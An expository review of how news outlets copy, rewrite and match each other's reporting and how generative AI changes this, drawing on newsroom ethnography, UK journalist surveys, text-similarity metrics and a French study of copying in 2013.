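# Generative AI and the copying of news between newsrooms: effects on originality, sourcing and the economics of news

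## How newsrooms use each other's reporting, and where AI enters

Imitation, in journalism, means basing a news story on another outlet's published story, whether by copying it, rewriting it or following it up. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025) describes imitation as a defining characteristic of news production. Original reporting, by contrast, uses information an outlet gathered itself through interviews, documents or observation. Newsrooms now also have large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. An LLM can turn another outlet's article into a new one in seconds. How much that matters depends on the kind of imitation.

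### One story and five ways to use it

In an invented case, a reporter at a small-town daily, the Harwick Courier, spends three weeks on the council's payment records and obtains an unpublished audit. It shows that the council paid £340,000 to a paving firm owned by the mayor's brother-in-law. The mayor resigns at six on Monday evening, and the Courier, the only newsroom with the audit, publishes within minutes.

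The regional broadcaster learns of it at once, because somebody on its web desk keeps the Courier's site open all day. Watching rivals like this produces no story by itself. According to Nieman Lab's *The news we get is McDonald's* (2010), the communications scholar Pablo Boczkowski found that two Argentine newspapers had made it a full-time job.

A reporter at the nearest city's newspaper phones a councillor and persuades him to confirm the payment and read out two pages of the audit, and the paper runs its own story that night. American reporters call confirming a rival's story with one's own sources "matching". Washingtonian's *How the New York Times and Washington Post Reproduce and Credit Each Other's...* (2017) followed five exclusives from one paper to the other. The second paper credited the first every time, but only between the fifth and twelfth paragraphs, and it linked to the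 original in two of the five cases. Other newsrooms may drop the credit once they have matched the story. For *Who gets the credit when a story breaks?*, Robertson asked 46 Canadian newsrooms about crediting competitors. Of the 20 that answered, eight said they often name a competitor only when they cannot verify the story themselves. None admitted to running similar stories without attribution, though newsrooms that do so had little reason to reply.

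A writer at a national news site spends twenty minutes putting the Courier's article into different words, without making a phone call. The writer moves the brother-in-law up to the first line and publishes 300 words. This is called rewriting, or "ripping" in British newsrooms. The new article may or may not name the Courier. It contains nothing that the Courier did not find, so if the Courier has the sum wrong, the national site does too.

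A radio station that subscribes to a news agency pays for the right to publish the agency's reports word for word on its website, even though the matching texts can look like plagiarism. Under Reuters' guidelines, a customer that reproduces all or nearly all of an item must display a credit to the agency. A customer that uses facts and quotes from the item in its own story must attribute them.

Last, a morning newsletter gives the resignation one sentence and a link to the Courier. This is aggregation, and some readers will click through to the Courier's original report.

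Newsrooms blend these methods. In 2013 a Reuters editor called for a rewrite followed by a match, telling staff to pick up a rival's solid scoop immediately if it might move a stock and then start calling sources, according to The Baron's *Editor's 'ethically dubious' order challenged* (2013). The Online News Association's guide *Plagiarism and attribution* describes another hybrid, in which a reporter contacts many of the same people as the first outlet and produces a story "neither plagiarized nor original".

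### Why newsrooms do it

The first reason newsrooms use each other's reporting is fear of missing a story. Editors have to explain why they don't have the mayor's resignation on Tuesday morning, but not why they ran the same story as everyone else, an imbalance that Boczkowski also noticed. The second reason is cost. The Courier spent three weeks of a reporter's time on its story, and the national site spent twenty minutes. The third is speed, which matters most to the agencies because their financial clients trade on what they read.

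Editors also use rivals to check their own news judgement. The Reynolds Center's *When you get scooped* (2013) advises scooped reporters to start by considering how big the story is, whether it is accurate and whether other outlets are picking it up. The advice is sensible but partly circular, because each outlet that picks up the story gives others a reason to do the same.

Much of this is legitimate. People outside Harwick have an interest in how councils spend money, and the Courier cannot reach them all. A second newsroom's confirmation also makes the story harder to deny. Washingtonian gives this as one reason matching revived under a White House whose explanations kept changing. A reporter making calls to match the story may also find a second paving contract.

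A plain rewrite is harder to justify. It brings the story to more readers but adds no evidence, and readers can mistake ten rewrites of one article for ten separate reports. Nelson Graves, a former Reuters editor, gives an example of the risk in The Baron's *News judgment and the pressure to pick up*. Reuters picked up a report by the Japanese business daily Nikkei that President Obama "will name" Larry Summers to head the US central bank. Two days later Summers withdrew. Reuters had attributed the report to Nikkei, so its readers could at least trace the false story to its source. Rewriting can also take credit away from the original reporter. A Hawaii reporter in Civil Beat's *When should you credit your media competitors* (2017) compared the experience to clearing and planting a garden, only for another reporter to turn up with a hose and take the praise.

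### The same evening with an LLM

If every newsroom in the Monday example had AI, software at the broadcaster could check the Courier's site every minute, and an LLM could send the desk a two-line summary of anything new. Nobody there would have to keep the site open. Similar tools exist. The 14 British journalists and editors interviewed for *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (Spilsbury, 2026) listed monitoring news websites among their uses of AI. The Associated Press has tools that scan overnight news and podcasts for developments worth reporting, according to a vendor's account, OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026). At the New York Times, an LLM transcribes and summarises dozens of podcasts, and reporters get the results by email, according to Nieman Lab, quoted in Willison (2026).

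The next step is choosing which stories to pursue. The Philadelphia Inquirer has a tool that summarises public meetings and ranks what happened in them on a newsworthiness scale that its journalists created. A similar tool could also rank the stories on a rival's home page.

The LLM then writes a draft. In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Ramachandran, the agency's chief technology officer, writes that generative AI has cut the time from transcript to first draft from hours to seconds. It can also restyle existing articles. AP converts its articles into broadcast scripts, and Spilsbury's interviewees described adapting one title's content for other publications, regions and audiences. These publishers are reworking their own material, but doing the same to the Courier's article is ripping. Axios also has a custom chatbot that reviews a story and suggests a sharper headline.

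AI lowers the cost of matching a story less than it lowers the cost of rewriting one. If the proof is in public council minutes, an LLM can find them and compare the figures. But if a reporter has to get it from a councillor who talks only to reporters she knows, the phone call takes as long as before. A newsroom short of money therefore has a stronger reason than before to rewrite the story instead of confirming it.

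Nishal and Diakopoulos (2024) mapped these tasks for a 2023 workshop in *Envisioning the Applications and Implications of Generative AI for News Media*. They expected LLMs to supplement journalists' ways of finding news, not replace them. In a Reuters Institute survey late in 2024, only 22% of British journalists used AI for story research at least once a month, and only 16% used it that often for parts of articles such as headlines. Some publishers have since combined the steps into a single process. Tobitt, in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*, describes a trial that the Belgian publisher presented in February 2026. One AI agent (an LLM set up to do a task by itself) picks the stories, another writes them, others do the legal and factual checks, and a person reviews and publishes the result. The possible sources include the agencies AFP, Reuters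 and Belga, and the public broadcaster VRT, which competes with Mediahuis for audience.

*Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes outlets run by AI agents, of which one database lists about 30 worldwide. At Redazione Zero, in Italy, two agents gather the news each morning, others write and check it, and no person approves a story before it appears. RuntimeWire, an American outlet, published a story about six minutes after its founder fed the transcript of a conference talk into the system, three hours ahead of Wired. Such speed does not prove copying, since the story started from the talk and not from a rival's article.

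### How an LLM rewrites, and what it brings in unasked

Suppose the writer at the national site pastes in the Courier's article and asks for 300 words in the site's own style. The LLM receives the instruction and the article as one text. It calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every piece of a word), adds a likely one to the end and repeats this until the article is complete. Having the Courier's story in the input makes "audit" a much more likely word than "earthquake", and the request for fresh wording raises the odds of "stepped down" relative to "resigned". This process doesn't compare the finished sentences with the Courier's, so a newsroom that wants such a check must add it separately.

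Johansen and Baumann simulated imitation by having LLMs rewrite Danish news from 2022. In single-source rewriting, they told the LLM to restructure and expand on one article in a named outlet's usual style while keeping to the original's length. In multi-source rewriting, they gave it two articles to combine. When the LLM DeepSeek-V3.2 and journalists adapted the same news agency articles for the same outlets, the LLM left out 25.4% of the named entities (specific people, organisations and places) and the journalists left out 11.8%. The comparison covers 1,700 articles, but the journalists did not work from the instructions given to the LLM, and a count of missing names does not show whether those names mattered.

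An LLM with web search can do all this without anyone supplying an article. The writer types "300 words on the Harwick mayor's resignation" and names no source. The system searches the web, fetches some of the pages it finds and adds passages from them to the LLM's input, which the LLM uses as it would a pasted article. At seven on Monday evening, the Courier's article is the only page that reports the audit, so the writer gets a rewrite of an article she has never opened. Unless the tool shows its links and she follows them, she may think the text is general knowledge.

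Either way, the draft may contain hallucinations, which are statements that are false or have no support in the sources. Suppose it reads, "The mayor, 58, resigned on Monday after the audit found fraud." The Courier gave no age, and the audit described a payment without calling it fraud. The model added both details because such words are likely in a story of this type. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on how to judge summaries, counts a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially implies, every factual claim in it. Paraphrasing "resigned" as "stepped down" would pass this test, but adding the mayor's age would fail it even if the age turned out to be correct.

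*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested three LLMs on 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and found that unsupported additions of this sort were the main failure in all three. Trial records are not news articles, so the finding is a better guide to the kind of error to expect in a rewrite than to how often it will occur.

### Three ways to measure overlap

Verbatim matching looks for runs of identical words. The Courier's sentence "The mayor resigned on Monday after the audit" and the sentence "The mayor resigned on Monday, a clerk said" share a run of five. Plagiarism checkers that search the web for similar wording start from this idea. The method takes little computing power, and a long run is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it can miss paraphrases, which an LLM can easily produce in large numbers. "The town's leader stepped down once examiners had gone through the books" does not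 share even two consecutive words with the Courier's sentence.

ROUGE-L, a looser measure, is the share of one text's words that reappear in the same order in another text, with gaps allowed. The longest sequence that the Courier's eight words share with "After the audit the mayor resigned" is three words, either "the mayor resigned" or "after the audit", so the score is 3/8, or 0.375. Dropping two words from the original gives "The mayor resigned after the audit". The longest identical run is still three words, but six of the eight original words now reappear in order, so ROUGE-L rises to 0.75. The paraphrase about the town's leader scores 0.25, all of it from the word "the".

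A high ROUGE-L score does not show that a summary is accurate. "The deputy mayor resigned on Monday after the audit" contains all eight of the Courier's words in order, so it scores a perfect 1 even though it names the wrong person. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) cites earlier work by Maynez and colleagues, who found that ROUGE scores did not track whether summaries were faithful.

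The third measure compares meaning instead of wording. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists agree in direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the lists number by number, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the calculation. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and each list has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89.

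Comparing articles by meaning detects paraphrases that verbatim matching misses, because "stepped down" and "resigned" mean nearly the same thing. In Johansen and Baumann's simulation, rewrites by the LLM GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.914 to the article they came from, while human-written articles on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.769 to one another.

That second figure also calls for caution, because articles about the same event resemble each other whether or not anyone copied. Two reporters who sat through the same council meeting may well produce a high score. Agency copy also raises scores. When Johansen and Baumann removed the articles that relied on Ritzau, Denmark's national agency, average similarity within topics fell by 0.076. If the Courier and the national site have similar articles, a researcher needs the times of publication to tell which site took from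 the other, because the score is the same either way.

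## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys in newsrooms

Researchers have spent time in newsrooms and asked journalists about their work to learn why two newsrooms run the same story, which similarity scores can't show. Boczkowski writes that scholars have long regarded mimicry as a staple of editorial routines but have largely overlooked technology's role in it. In his own fieldwork in Argentina from 2005 to 2007, he recorded what changed when newsrooms could see each other's stories all day.

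### Boczkowski's study of Argentine newsrooms

In *News at Work* (2010), Boczkowski asks why journalists make the news more alike even though they dislike the result, and why readers put up with it. He studied two leading newspapers in Buenos Aires, Clarín and La Nación, along with their websites and a third news site, Infobae.com. In a review of the book, Weiss (2011) singles out its combination of newsroom observation, interviews with journalists and 50 readers, and content analysis. The content analysis covered 927 print and 1,620 online articles, according to Nieman Lab.

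Part of the observation took place at Clarin.com, the country's largest online news operation. In 2004 the site had split its newsroom into a unit for breaking or "hard" news, Ultimo Momento, and a unit for features or "soft" news, Conexiones. CJR's *True to Form* describes what Boczkowski saw there in 2005. Only a hallway separated the two units. In Ultimo Momento, journalists sat in three crowded rows, scanned several screens at once and often shouted to each other. Each had to write six or seven stories a day, and most took less than two hours. They took their material largely from agency copy, Clarín's print edition and other news sites. When they updated a story, they usually wrote a new headline and opening and changed little else. In Conexiones, people worked quietly, often with headphones on. Each journalist wrote two or three stories a week, and each story needed at least three sources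 of new information.

Both units could open the same rival websites, so access alone cannot explain the imitation. The units had different quotas, deadlines and rules about sources. They also covered different subjects, and breaking news gives journalists more to imitate because several outlets cover the same event at once. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it suggests that the effect of AI will depend on how editors use the time it saves. An editor who raises the quota will probably get more rewriting than one who insists on three new sources.

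Monitoring gradually turned into imitation. When newspapers existed only in print, editors generally saw a rival's story too late for that day's edition. Websites let each newsroom follow the other's stories as they appeared. The full-time monitor at each paper, called the "cablera", sat in the middle of the newsroom, ate lunch at the desk, and followed competitors' sites along with cable feeds and radio transcripts. The cablera sent anything relevant by instant message to reporters who had quotas to fill. Reporters could quickly write a story that a rival had already published, and ignoring it was risky. The pace also left them less time to talk to sources, who might have supplied different details. Each new version then appeared on a website that the rival's staff were also watching.

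In a 2007 article, Boczkowski and de Santos measured homogeneity, which they defined as the degree to which different media focus on the same stories during one news cycle. They compared print newspapers over a decade and online home pages over 24 hours. They counted a story as hard news if it appeared in print within 24 hours of the main events, or online within two hours. The print newspapers grew more alike, which the researchers tied to the websites' practice of publishing breaking stories during the day. The home pages grew more alike as the day went on. By 2005, stories overlapped heavily across print and online outlets.

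Boczkowski and de Santos could rule out some other explanations. One was that the newspapers copied more because they had lost many reporters after Argentina's 2002 economic crisis. But neither newspaper made mass layoffs of full-time newsroom staff after the crisis, partly because a clause in the union contract made dismissals expensive. Another was that an extra row of stories on La Nación's evening home page created the overlaps, but the results held when the researchers left that row out.

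A stronger objection is that hard news took up more of the home pages as the day went on, and every newsroom has to cover a train crash whether or not it watches its rivals. The measure also covers only the choice of stories. According to Weiss, the book's content analysis also compared headlines, placement, length and photographs. Coverage was more alike online, while presentation was more alike in print. The newsroom observation makes imitation a more plausible explanation than coincidence, but it cannot show how much of the increase in similarity came from imitation.

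Readers noticed how similar the news was. "You get everything from the same wool," a 40-year-old teacher named Vanina told Boczkowski. She felt that the news had something monopolistic about it. Yet readers kept coming back, and their reading habits may help explain why. Many followed the news at work. In a video for Nieman Lab, Boczkowski explained that they looked through a home page thoroughly once, early in the day, and later returned for 15 or 20 seconds, or perhaps a minute, to check one story. In that time a reader can learn that the mayor of Harwick has resigned, but can hardly find out which newsroom obtained the audit.

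Readers' tastes do not seem to have caused the similarity either. Boczkowski compared the stories that journalists put at the top of each site with the ten that readers clicked most. The journalists' choices were more alike from site to site than the readers' were. If outlets had converged because their audiences wanted the same stories, one would expect the clicks to be at least as similar across sites.

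The fieldwork covers only two newspapers in one city and is about two decades old. Boczkowski argues that his conclusions apply to other countries. Weiss finds his argument persuasive but asks for similar studies elsewhere to test it.

### Large websites and an agency desk

For *Competitors' news coverage as a source within economic and symbolic power relations*, Lim (2012) surveyed online journalists by email. They reported using competitors' coverage as a source for news updates, citing it frequently, and concentrating on its context and theme when updating their own stories. A journalist's personal characteristics made no difference. Journalists at large sites used competitors' coverage more often than they ignored it, so imitation is not confined to newsrooms too small to do their own reporting. The answers about citing are less reliable, because journalists have a reason to mention when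 they gave credit and forget when they didn't.

For *Power relations among popular news websites for posting headlines*, researchers observed 13 popular Korean news sites from outside, recording their top headlines every hour for a week. The top-ranked sites were often the first to post a headline, so smaller sites may have been following them. But large sites also have more staff and may be quicker to report an event that everyone is covering.

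The anthropologist Dominic Boyer spent time in three German newsrooms for his book *The Life Informatic*: the Frankfurt office of the Associated Press, the web portal T-online and the public radio station MDR Info. *Caught on a fast-moving train* (Bridges, 2013) gives Boyer's count of what one agency editor, Georg, did in four hours. Georg edited or wrote 18 bulletins, made or took 14 phone calls, and sent 28 emails and instant messages. He also checked his own news feeds 34 times, scrolled through competitors' news tickers five times, listened to four radio bulletins and watched television news twice. Editors in this job averaged 97 distractions an hour, and their shifts lasted no more than five hours because the work required so much concentration.

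Georg looked at rivals' tickers in between everything else, though by the count they took up only a small part of his attention. An editor who works like this may be unable to say afterwards which screen gave him the idea for a story, which is a problem for any survey that asks journalists where their ideas come from. Some of the journalists Boyer observed also felt that competitors' actions and website traffic figures were overriding their own judgement of what was news.

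The news portal T-online produced almost no original reporting. A German radio journalist told Boyer that such portals were "like used information dealers". T-online's staff fiercely defended their work, saying that they did extra background research online, rewrote copy to suit their audience and added multimedia. If an LLM does the research and rewriting, the person who runs it can claim less credit.

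Boyer argued that news organisations had become so good at watching each other that covering major events no longer gave any of them a distinct identity. Bridges concludes that they will need local or specialist reporting to stand out. Powers and Benson (2014), in *Is the Internet Homogenizing or Diversifying the News?*, describe reasons both to copy and to differ. Newsrooms with fewer staff must publish around the clock and can easily watch their rivals, which gives them strong incentives to copy. But the internet also makes distant outlets compete directly, and an outlet may respond by offering something the others lack. LLMs could strengthen the case for either strategy, since copying a story takes less work with them, but so does matching a copied story.

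### What British journalists use AI for

*AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) reports the results of the Reuters Institute survey mentioned earlier, which 1,004 journalists answered between August and November 2024. Respondents first saw a definition of AI that included rule-based automation as well as machine learning. They then answered the question "How frequently do you personally work with AI in these journalistic tasks?" for a list of 31 tasks.

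Among respondents, 27% used AI for at least one task every day and 56% did so at least once a week, while 16% had never used it. The most common uses had little to do with other outlets' stories. At least once a month, 49% used AI for transcription or captioning, 33% for translation, and 30% for grammar checking or copy-editing.

Several other tasks could equally involve a rival's article or material the journalist gathered. The table applies five of these tasks to the Harwick story. The percentages come from Thurman and colleagues, and the examples are invented.

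| Task in the questionnaire | Never use AI for it | Example with the Courier's article | Example without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story research | 69% | Asking a chatbot about the mayor and getting the Courier's findings | Searching company records for the paving firm |
| Summarisation | 71% | Condensing the article | Condensing the audit |
| Media monitoring/event detection | 80% | Watching the Courier's website | Watching social media for reports of a fire |
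| Reversioning text articles | 85% | Turning the article into a social media post | Doing the same with the newsroom's own article |
| Generating first drafts of text articles | 85% | Ripping the article | Writing up notes from an interview |

About 15% of journalists said they had ever used AI for a first draft, and 10% said they did so at least once a month. Only some of those drafts can have started from another outlet's article. If their answers were accurate, no more than roughly 15% of journalists had used AI to rewrite another outlet's article at the time, and no more than roughly 10% did so every month.

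The figure for monitoring is a poorer guide to what newsrooms do. One cablera served a whole newsroom, and one piece of software could do the same, so most reporters might never operate it even where it affects their daily work. Thurman and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low figures on page layout and comment moderation, which few journalists handle personally. Some newsrooms do use AI for monitoring, as Spilsbury's interviewees reported. The category also combines watching other media with detecting events, so even a higher figure would not measure how many journalists had software following their competitors.

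AI use varied by subject, much as it did between the two units at Clarin.com. The survey found that 43% of business journalists said they used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 21% of lifestyle journalists. Thurman and colleagues point to the amount of data in business reporting and the speed it demands. A tool that produces text in seconds could help business reporters match a rival's market-moving story within minutes, but the survey did not cover whether they used AI this way.

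The sample is large, but the response rate was low. The Reuters Institute researchers emailed 18,263 journalists chosen at random from a list of about 40,000. They put the response rate at 5.5%, or somewhat higher because many invitations never arrived. The respondents were older and more often male than the journalists in the 2021 census of England and Wales. The researchers acknowledge that men's greater willingness to use AI may have affected who replied, which would make the survey overstate AI use. However, AI use is probably higher now than the 2024 figures, since models have improved for two years and respondents overwhelmingly expected their outlets to use more AI.

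In the last quarter of 2024, the Thomson Reuters Foundation ran a smaller survey of more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries, mainly in the Global South and emerging economies. Nearly half used AI daily, compared with 27% in Britain. Working conditions in those countries may explain part of the gap, but so may the choice of respondents. All of them had attended the foundation's training programmes, and journalists who seek out training may also be quicker to try new tools.

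### Hopes of more time for reporting

Publishers often justify AI by arguing that it frees journalists for work that only they can do. If so, the hours saved on transcription could go into original reporting. *Breaking the News?* (Mattis and de Vreese, 2025) reviewed 127 publications on generative AI and journalism and found the same hope among journalists. In the interview studies it covered, journalists also feared bias, inaccuracy, weaker editorial control and growing competition. Many worry most about automating the tasks they consider the essence of journalism.

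The British survey gives little support to this hope. Frequent AI users were more likely than others to feel that they spent too much time on low-level tasks. They were no happier with the time they had for complex and creative work, such as in-depth interviews and investigations, and the journalists who never used AI were the most satisfied with it. AI may have brought new chores, such as writing prompts and checking output, or journalists already overloaded with routine work may have turned to AI for relief. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and journalists' satisfaction with how they spend their time is a loose measure of how much original reporting they do.

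Lewis, Zamith and Dodds, in *Journalism in the Age of AI* (2026), expect the pattern to continue unless newsrooms deliberately choose to break it. They compare news work in this century to a hamster wheel, on which journalists run faster without getting anywhere, and argue that the present course of AI development speeds it up. Boczkowski's hard-news desk, with its quota of six or seven stories a day, fits the comparison well. They also question what counts as original reporting when AI synthesises existing information. Their own book is a small example of the difficulty, since they disclose that the LLM Claude contributed to the opening anecdotes, which retell events at the New York Times, the BBC, Wired and elsewhere.

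Of the British journalists surveyed, 54% were "extremely concerned" about AI's potential harm to the originality of journalistic content, nearly as many as were extremely concerned about accuracy. Journalists who used AI daily were considerably less worried than others across the seven possible harms in the questionnaire. They may have learned from experience that the risks are manageable, or they may have started using AI because they were less worried to begin with.

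### Control, as journalists describe it

For *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dodds, Yeung and colleagues interviewed 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers at Dutch media organisations. They describe newsrooms where journalists stay in charge of how AI is adopted. These newsrooms write guidelines and revise them as the technology develops, try out tools to see whether they need them, and assess what the systems can and cannot do. The researchers conclude that journalists' professional authority is adapting to AI and is not necessarily at risk from it.

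Interviews can show how people understand their own work, but these interviewees had reasons to emphasise control. Some of them manage innovation for a living, and editors are unlikely to want to tell a researcher that staff paste rivals' articles into a chatbot. Thirteen people also cannot represent a country's newsrooms. Mattis and de Vreese cite contrasting evidence from Brigham and colleagues (2024), who found journalists entering sensitive material into ChatGPT and publishing generated articles with only very minor edits. Both accounts may be true, since a newsroom can have careful procedures for the tools it buys while a reporter on deadline uses a free one outside those procedures.

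There is some sign of such private use in the British data. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which journalists used AI themselves, but eighth among those for which they said their main outlet used it. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some journalists may be uncomfortable telling colleagues that they use AI for research. A simpler explanation is that journalists do research on their own screens, so editors and colleagues are less likely to notice it than a transcription system that the whole newsroom shares.

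### The missing question about rivals' copy

None of the 31 tasks in the British questionnaire mentions another outlet's published story. The omission matters because the list influenced what people reported. When first asked in general terms how often they worked with AI, 36% of respondents answered "never". After they had gone through the list, the share who said they had never used AI fell to 16%. Thurman and colleagues think the list jogged people's memories. If so, asking about rewriting competitors' articles might uncover uses that "generating first drafts" does not bring to mind.

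The research that Mattis and de Vreese reviewed falls into four main lines: public perceptions, journalists' views of adoption, practical applications, and wider debate about AI. None of these is devoted to copying between outlets. This is weak evidence of a gap in the research as a whole, because their review concerned disinformation and studies in any of the four lines may touch on copying.

A better question would name the practice and ask about a recent period: "In the past week, did you give an AI tool an article from another news outlet and use the result in a story?" A single week would be easier to remember, and anonymity would make an honest answer less risky. Even so, a writer whose AI search tool had rewritten the Courier's article without her knowledge would truthfully answer no.

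## Text-matching studies of copying before generative AI

Comparing published texts can detect copying without relying on what journalists remember or will admit. If the articles are older than LLMs, the comparison also gives a baseline, because people or simple software must have done all the copying it finds. The main such study is *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2020), by an economist at Sciences Po and two researchers at France's national audiovisual archive. They gathered what the main French news outlets published online in 2013. The study first appeared as a working paper (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017), and the 2019 revision describes the method and results in detail.

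### How the French study traced copied text

The data covered 86 outlets: newspapers, television channels, radio stations, online-only sites and the news agency AFP. The researchers added Reuters' reports in French. Together they came to 2,552,442 documents, or about 7,000 a day, with fewer in July, when a heatwave broke some of the archive's servers.

Software then sorted the documents into stories. It turned each headline and text into a list of numbers that gave most weight to words that were frequent in that document but rare in the others. In the Harwick case, "paving" would count for a lot and "Monday" for little. The software grouped documents whose lists had a high cosine similarity and closed a group after 24 hours without a new document. The researchers kept only groups of more than ten documents from at least two outlets, which left 25,215 stories with an average of 34 documents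 each. As a check, they looked for the top stories a European Commission news monitor had listed each day and found 92% of them among their own.

Only a third of the documents belonged to one of these stories. The rest included local news that no other outlet covered, opinion pieces and one-off features. The results therefore describe news that several outlets ran, where one would expect the most copying. When the researchers also included smaller groups of documents, the share of original text rose from about 33% to nearly 39%.

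Within each story, the researchers put the documents in order of publication to see who was first and how quickly others followed. A program then compared each document with every earlier one in the same story. It searched for shared runs of five words and counted a passage as copied if the match was at least 100 characters long, or roughly 15 to 20 words. A copied sentence as short as "The mayor resigned on Monday after the audit" would not count on its own. The program traced each copied passage to the document where it first appeared.

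A document's originality rate is the share of its characters that match nothing published earlier in the story. If the national site copied 300 characters of a 1,000-character article from the Courier, the article's originality rate would be 70%. The first document in a story always has a rate of 100%.

Another program searched for credits like "as revealed by Le Monde". It had to distinguish these from sentences about Le Monde itself, such as news of an appointment there.

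### Copying in 2013

A second outlet took 169 minutes on average to cover a story, though a few slow cases raise that average. It took less than 22 minutes for half the stories, about four minutes or less for a quarter, and less than six seconds for a tenth. Some sites posted AFP's reports automatically, which explains times too short for anyone to rewrite an article, and generative AI can hardly make that kind of copying faster.

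Only 32.6% of the text in these stories was original. Nearly 22% of the articles were entirely original, while nearly 17% had less than 1% new text. Faster articles tended to be less original: the average originality rate was about 26% among the fastest twentieth and about 40% among the slowest twentieth.

Nearly three-quarters of the articles (72.8%) contained at least one passage from another outlet or an agency. Much of this was agency copy, which subscribers pay to reprint. With agency text excluded, the average article took 15.9% of its content from other outlets. Put another way, 69.3% of the text that did not come from an agency was original. Copying between competitors was therefore common, but it was a good deal smaller than the headline figure of 32.6% original text suggests. (Cagé discloses that she has sat on AFP's board since 2015.)

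Another measure is the share of each article that other outlets took. If the Courier's article had 2,000 characters, the 300 that the national site used would be 15% of it. In the French data the average was 9.4%. The detailed results show that this average covers all articles, including the majority that nobody copied, although the paper's introduction describes it as the share reproduced when an article is copied. Among articles that at least one other outlet copied, the average was 24.1%. For articles that broke a story, it was 25% if an ordinary outlet had published them and higher if an agency had. These figures combine what all outlets took, so a single copy would usually contain less. Someone who reads only the copy misses most of the original's text, though perhaps not its most important paragraph.

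French law allows outlets to quote one another if they name the source, but only 3.4% of articles named the competitor whose text they contained. That share stayed below 5% however much text an article copied. When the researchers included news agencies, the share giving credit rose from 4% to 32% as the amount of copied text increased. Cagé and colleagues suggest that naming an agency is easier because agencies don't compete for the same readers.

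This looks very different from what Canadian newsrooms told Robertson. None of them admitted to running similar stories without attribution. The method may explain part of the gap. If two sites print the same police statement, the program treats the later one as a copy, although the later site did not need to credit its rival. The true rate of crediting is probably higher than 3.4%, but still low unless shared statements account for nearly all the matches.

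### Whether readers preferred original articles

Copying does less harm to the outlet that did the reporting if readers go to the original anyway. The researchers could not test this directly because they did not know how many people read each article. They had each site's total daily page views for 58 of the websites, and the number of times people shared each article on Facebook and Twitter.

They first compared articles by the number of shares, adjusting for the story, the outlet and the date. Articles with an originality rate 50 percentage points higher received about 40% more Facebook shares and 17% more activity on Twitter. The article that broke a story received more than twice as many Facebook shares as otherwise expected.

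To estimate each article's readership, they divided each site's page views among its articles in several ways. Suppose the Courier's site had 100,000 page views on Monday and published 50 articles. The simplest method gives each article 2,000 views. A second method divides the views in proportion to Facebook shares, so if the article on the mayor's resignation attracted half of the site's shares that day, it gets 50,000 views. This probably overstates the readership of widely shared articles, because people also read articles that nobody shares, and half of the articles in the French data had no Facebook shares.

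To estimate readership another way, the researchers used Le Monde's readership figures for 17,314 articles published between April and August 2017. They ranked these articles by Facebook shares and by number of readers. An article that ranked ten percentile points higher by shares ranked, on average, 7.3 points higher by readers. They applied this relationship to the 2013 articles to estimate each one's readership rank, and from that its portion of the site's page views.

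They could then weight text by how many people read it. If a site publishes two articles of the same length, one original with 3,000 views and one copied with 1,000, original text makes up half of what it publishes but three-quarters of what people read. Original text was 32.5% of the French sites' output. Its share of what people read was 45.4% if every article had equal views, 55.7% using the Le Monde relationship and 61.4% if views followed Facebook shares. The 2017 version of *The Production of Information in an Online World* gave a single figure of 57.8% and concluded that reputation solved about 40% of the problem of copyright violation. The later range better shows how much the result depends on the method.

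All the methods found that original text made up a larger share of reading than of output, though the size of the gap is less certain. When the researchers removed agency text, original material made up 69.3% of output and between 79.7% and 84.4% of reading. The higher estimates were calculated using social media shares, so they do not independently confirm the finding about sharing. They also assume that sharing and reading were related in the same way at a local paper in 2013 as at Le Monde in 2017. In a 2013 survey, only 16% of French online news readers shared news on social networks, and they were younger than the rest.

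The lowest estimate avoids these assumptions, since it uses only the sites' measured audiences. Outlets with more original text had larger audiences, but this doesn't show that originality attracted them. A large national paper, for example, can afford more reporters and is also better known. When the researchers followed the same outlets from day to day, a 50-point rise in originality was associated with only 2.5% more visitors. A reputation may take years to affect an audience, so this doesn't rule out a larger long-term effect.

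Comparing articles on the same story gives better evidence, but a more original article may also be better written or more prominent on the home page. The link between originality and Facebook shares was stronger for outlets whose readers also used many other news sites, which fits the idea that readers seek out originals. At those outlets, a 50-point increase in originality was associated with 52% more shares, compared with 30% at outlets with more loyal readers. These figures don't show whether the extra readers bring in enough money to pay for the reporting.

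### Agency copy and variety in other countries

Danish news outlets also rely heavily on agency copy, as French ones do. Eleven Danish news organisations, including the public broadcaster, own the national agency, Ritzau. According to Euromedia Research Group's *Denmark*, a rival agency opened in 2012 and closed three years later because the market could not support both. Before running their simulation, Johansen and Baumann measured how much Danish outlets relied on Ritzau in 2022. They compared each article with the agency's reports from the same day and the days on either side, and treated a cosine similarity of 0.65 or more as a sign of reliance. Removing the matching articles cut the collection from 104,761 articles to 51,005 and the number of news topics from 9,267 to 5,338. Danish outlets had covered the topics that this removed mainly with agency copy, so readers who looked at a second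 site would often have found much the same report.

A newsroom that relies heavily on agency copy may still do its own reporting. The Reuters Institute says Danish newspapers take general news from the agency Ritzau so that their own journalists can work on exclusive stories. Audiences can get general news free elsewhere, so covering it is a poor use of a reporter's time.

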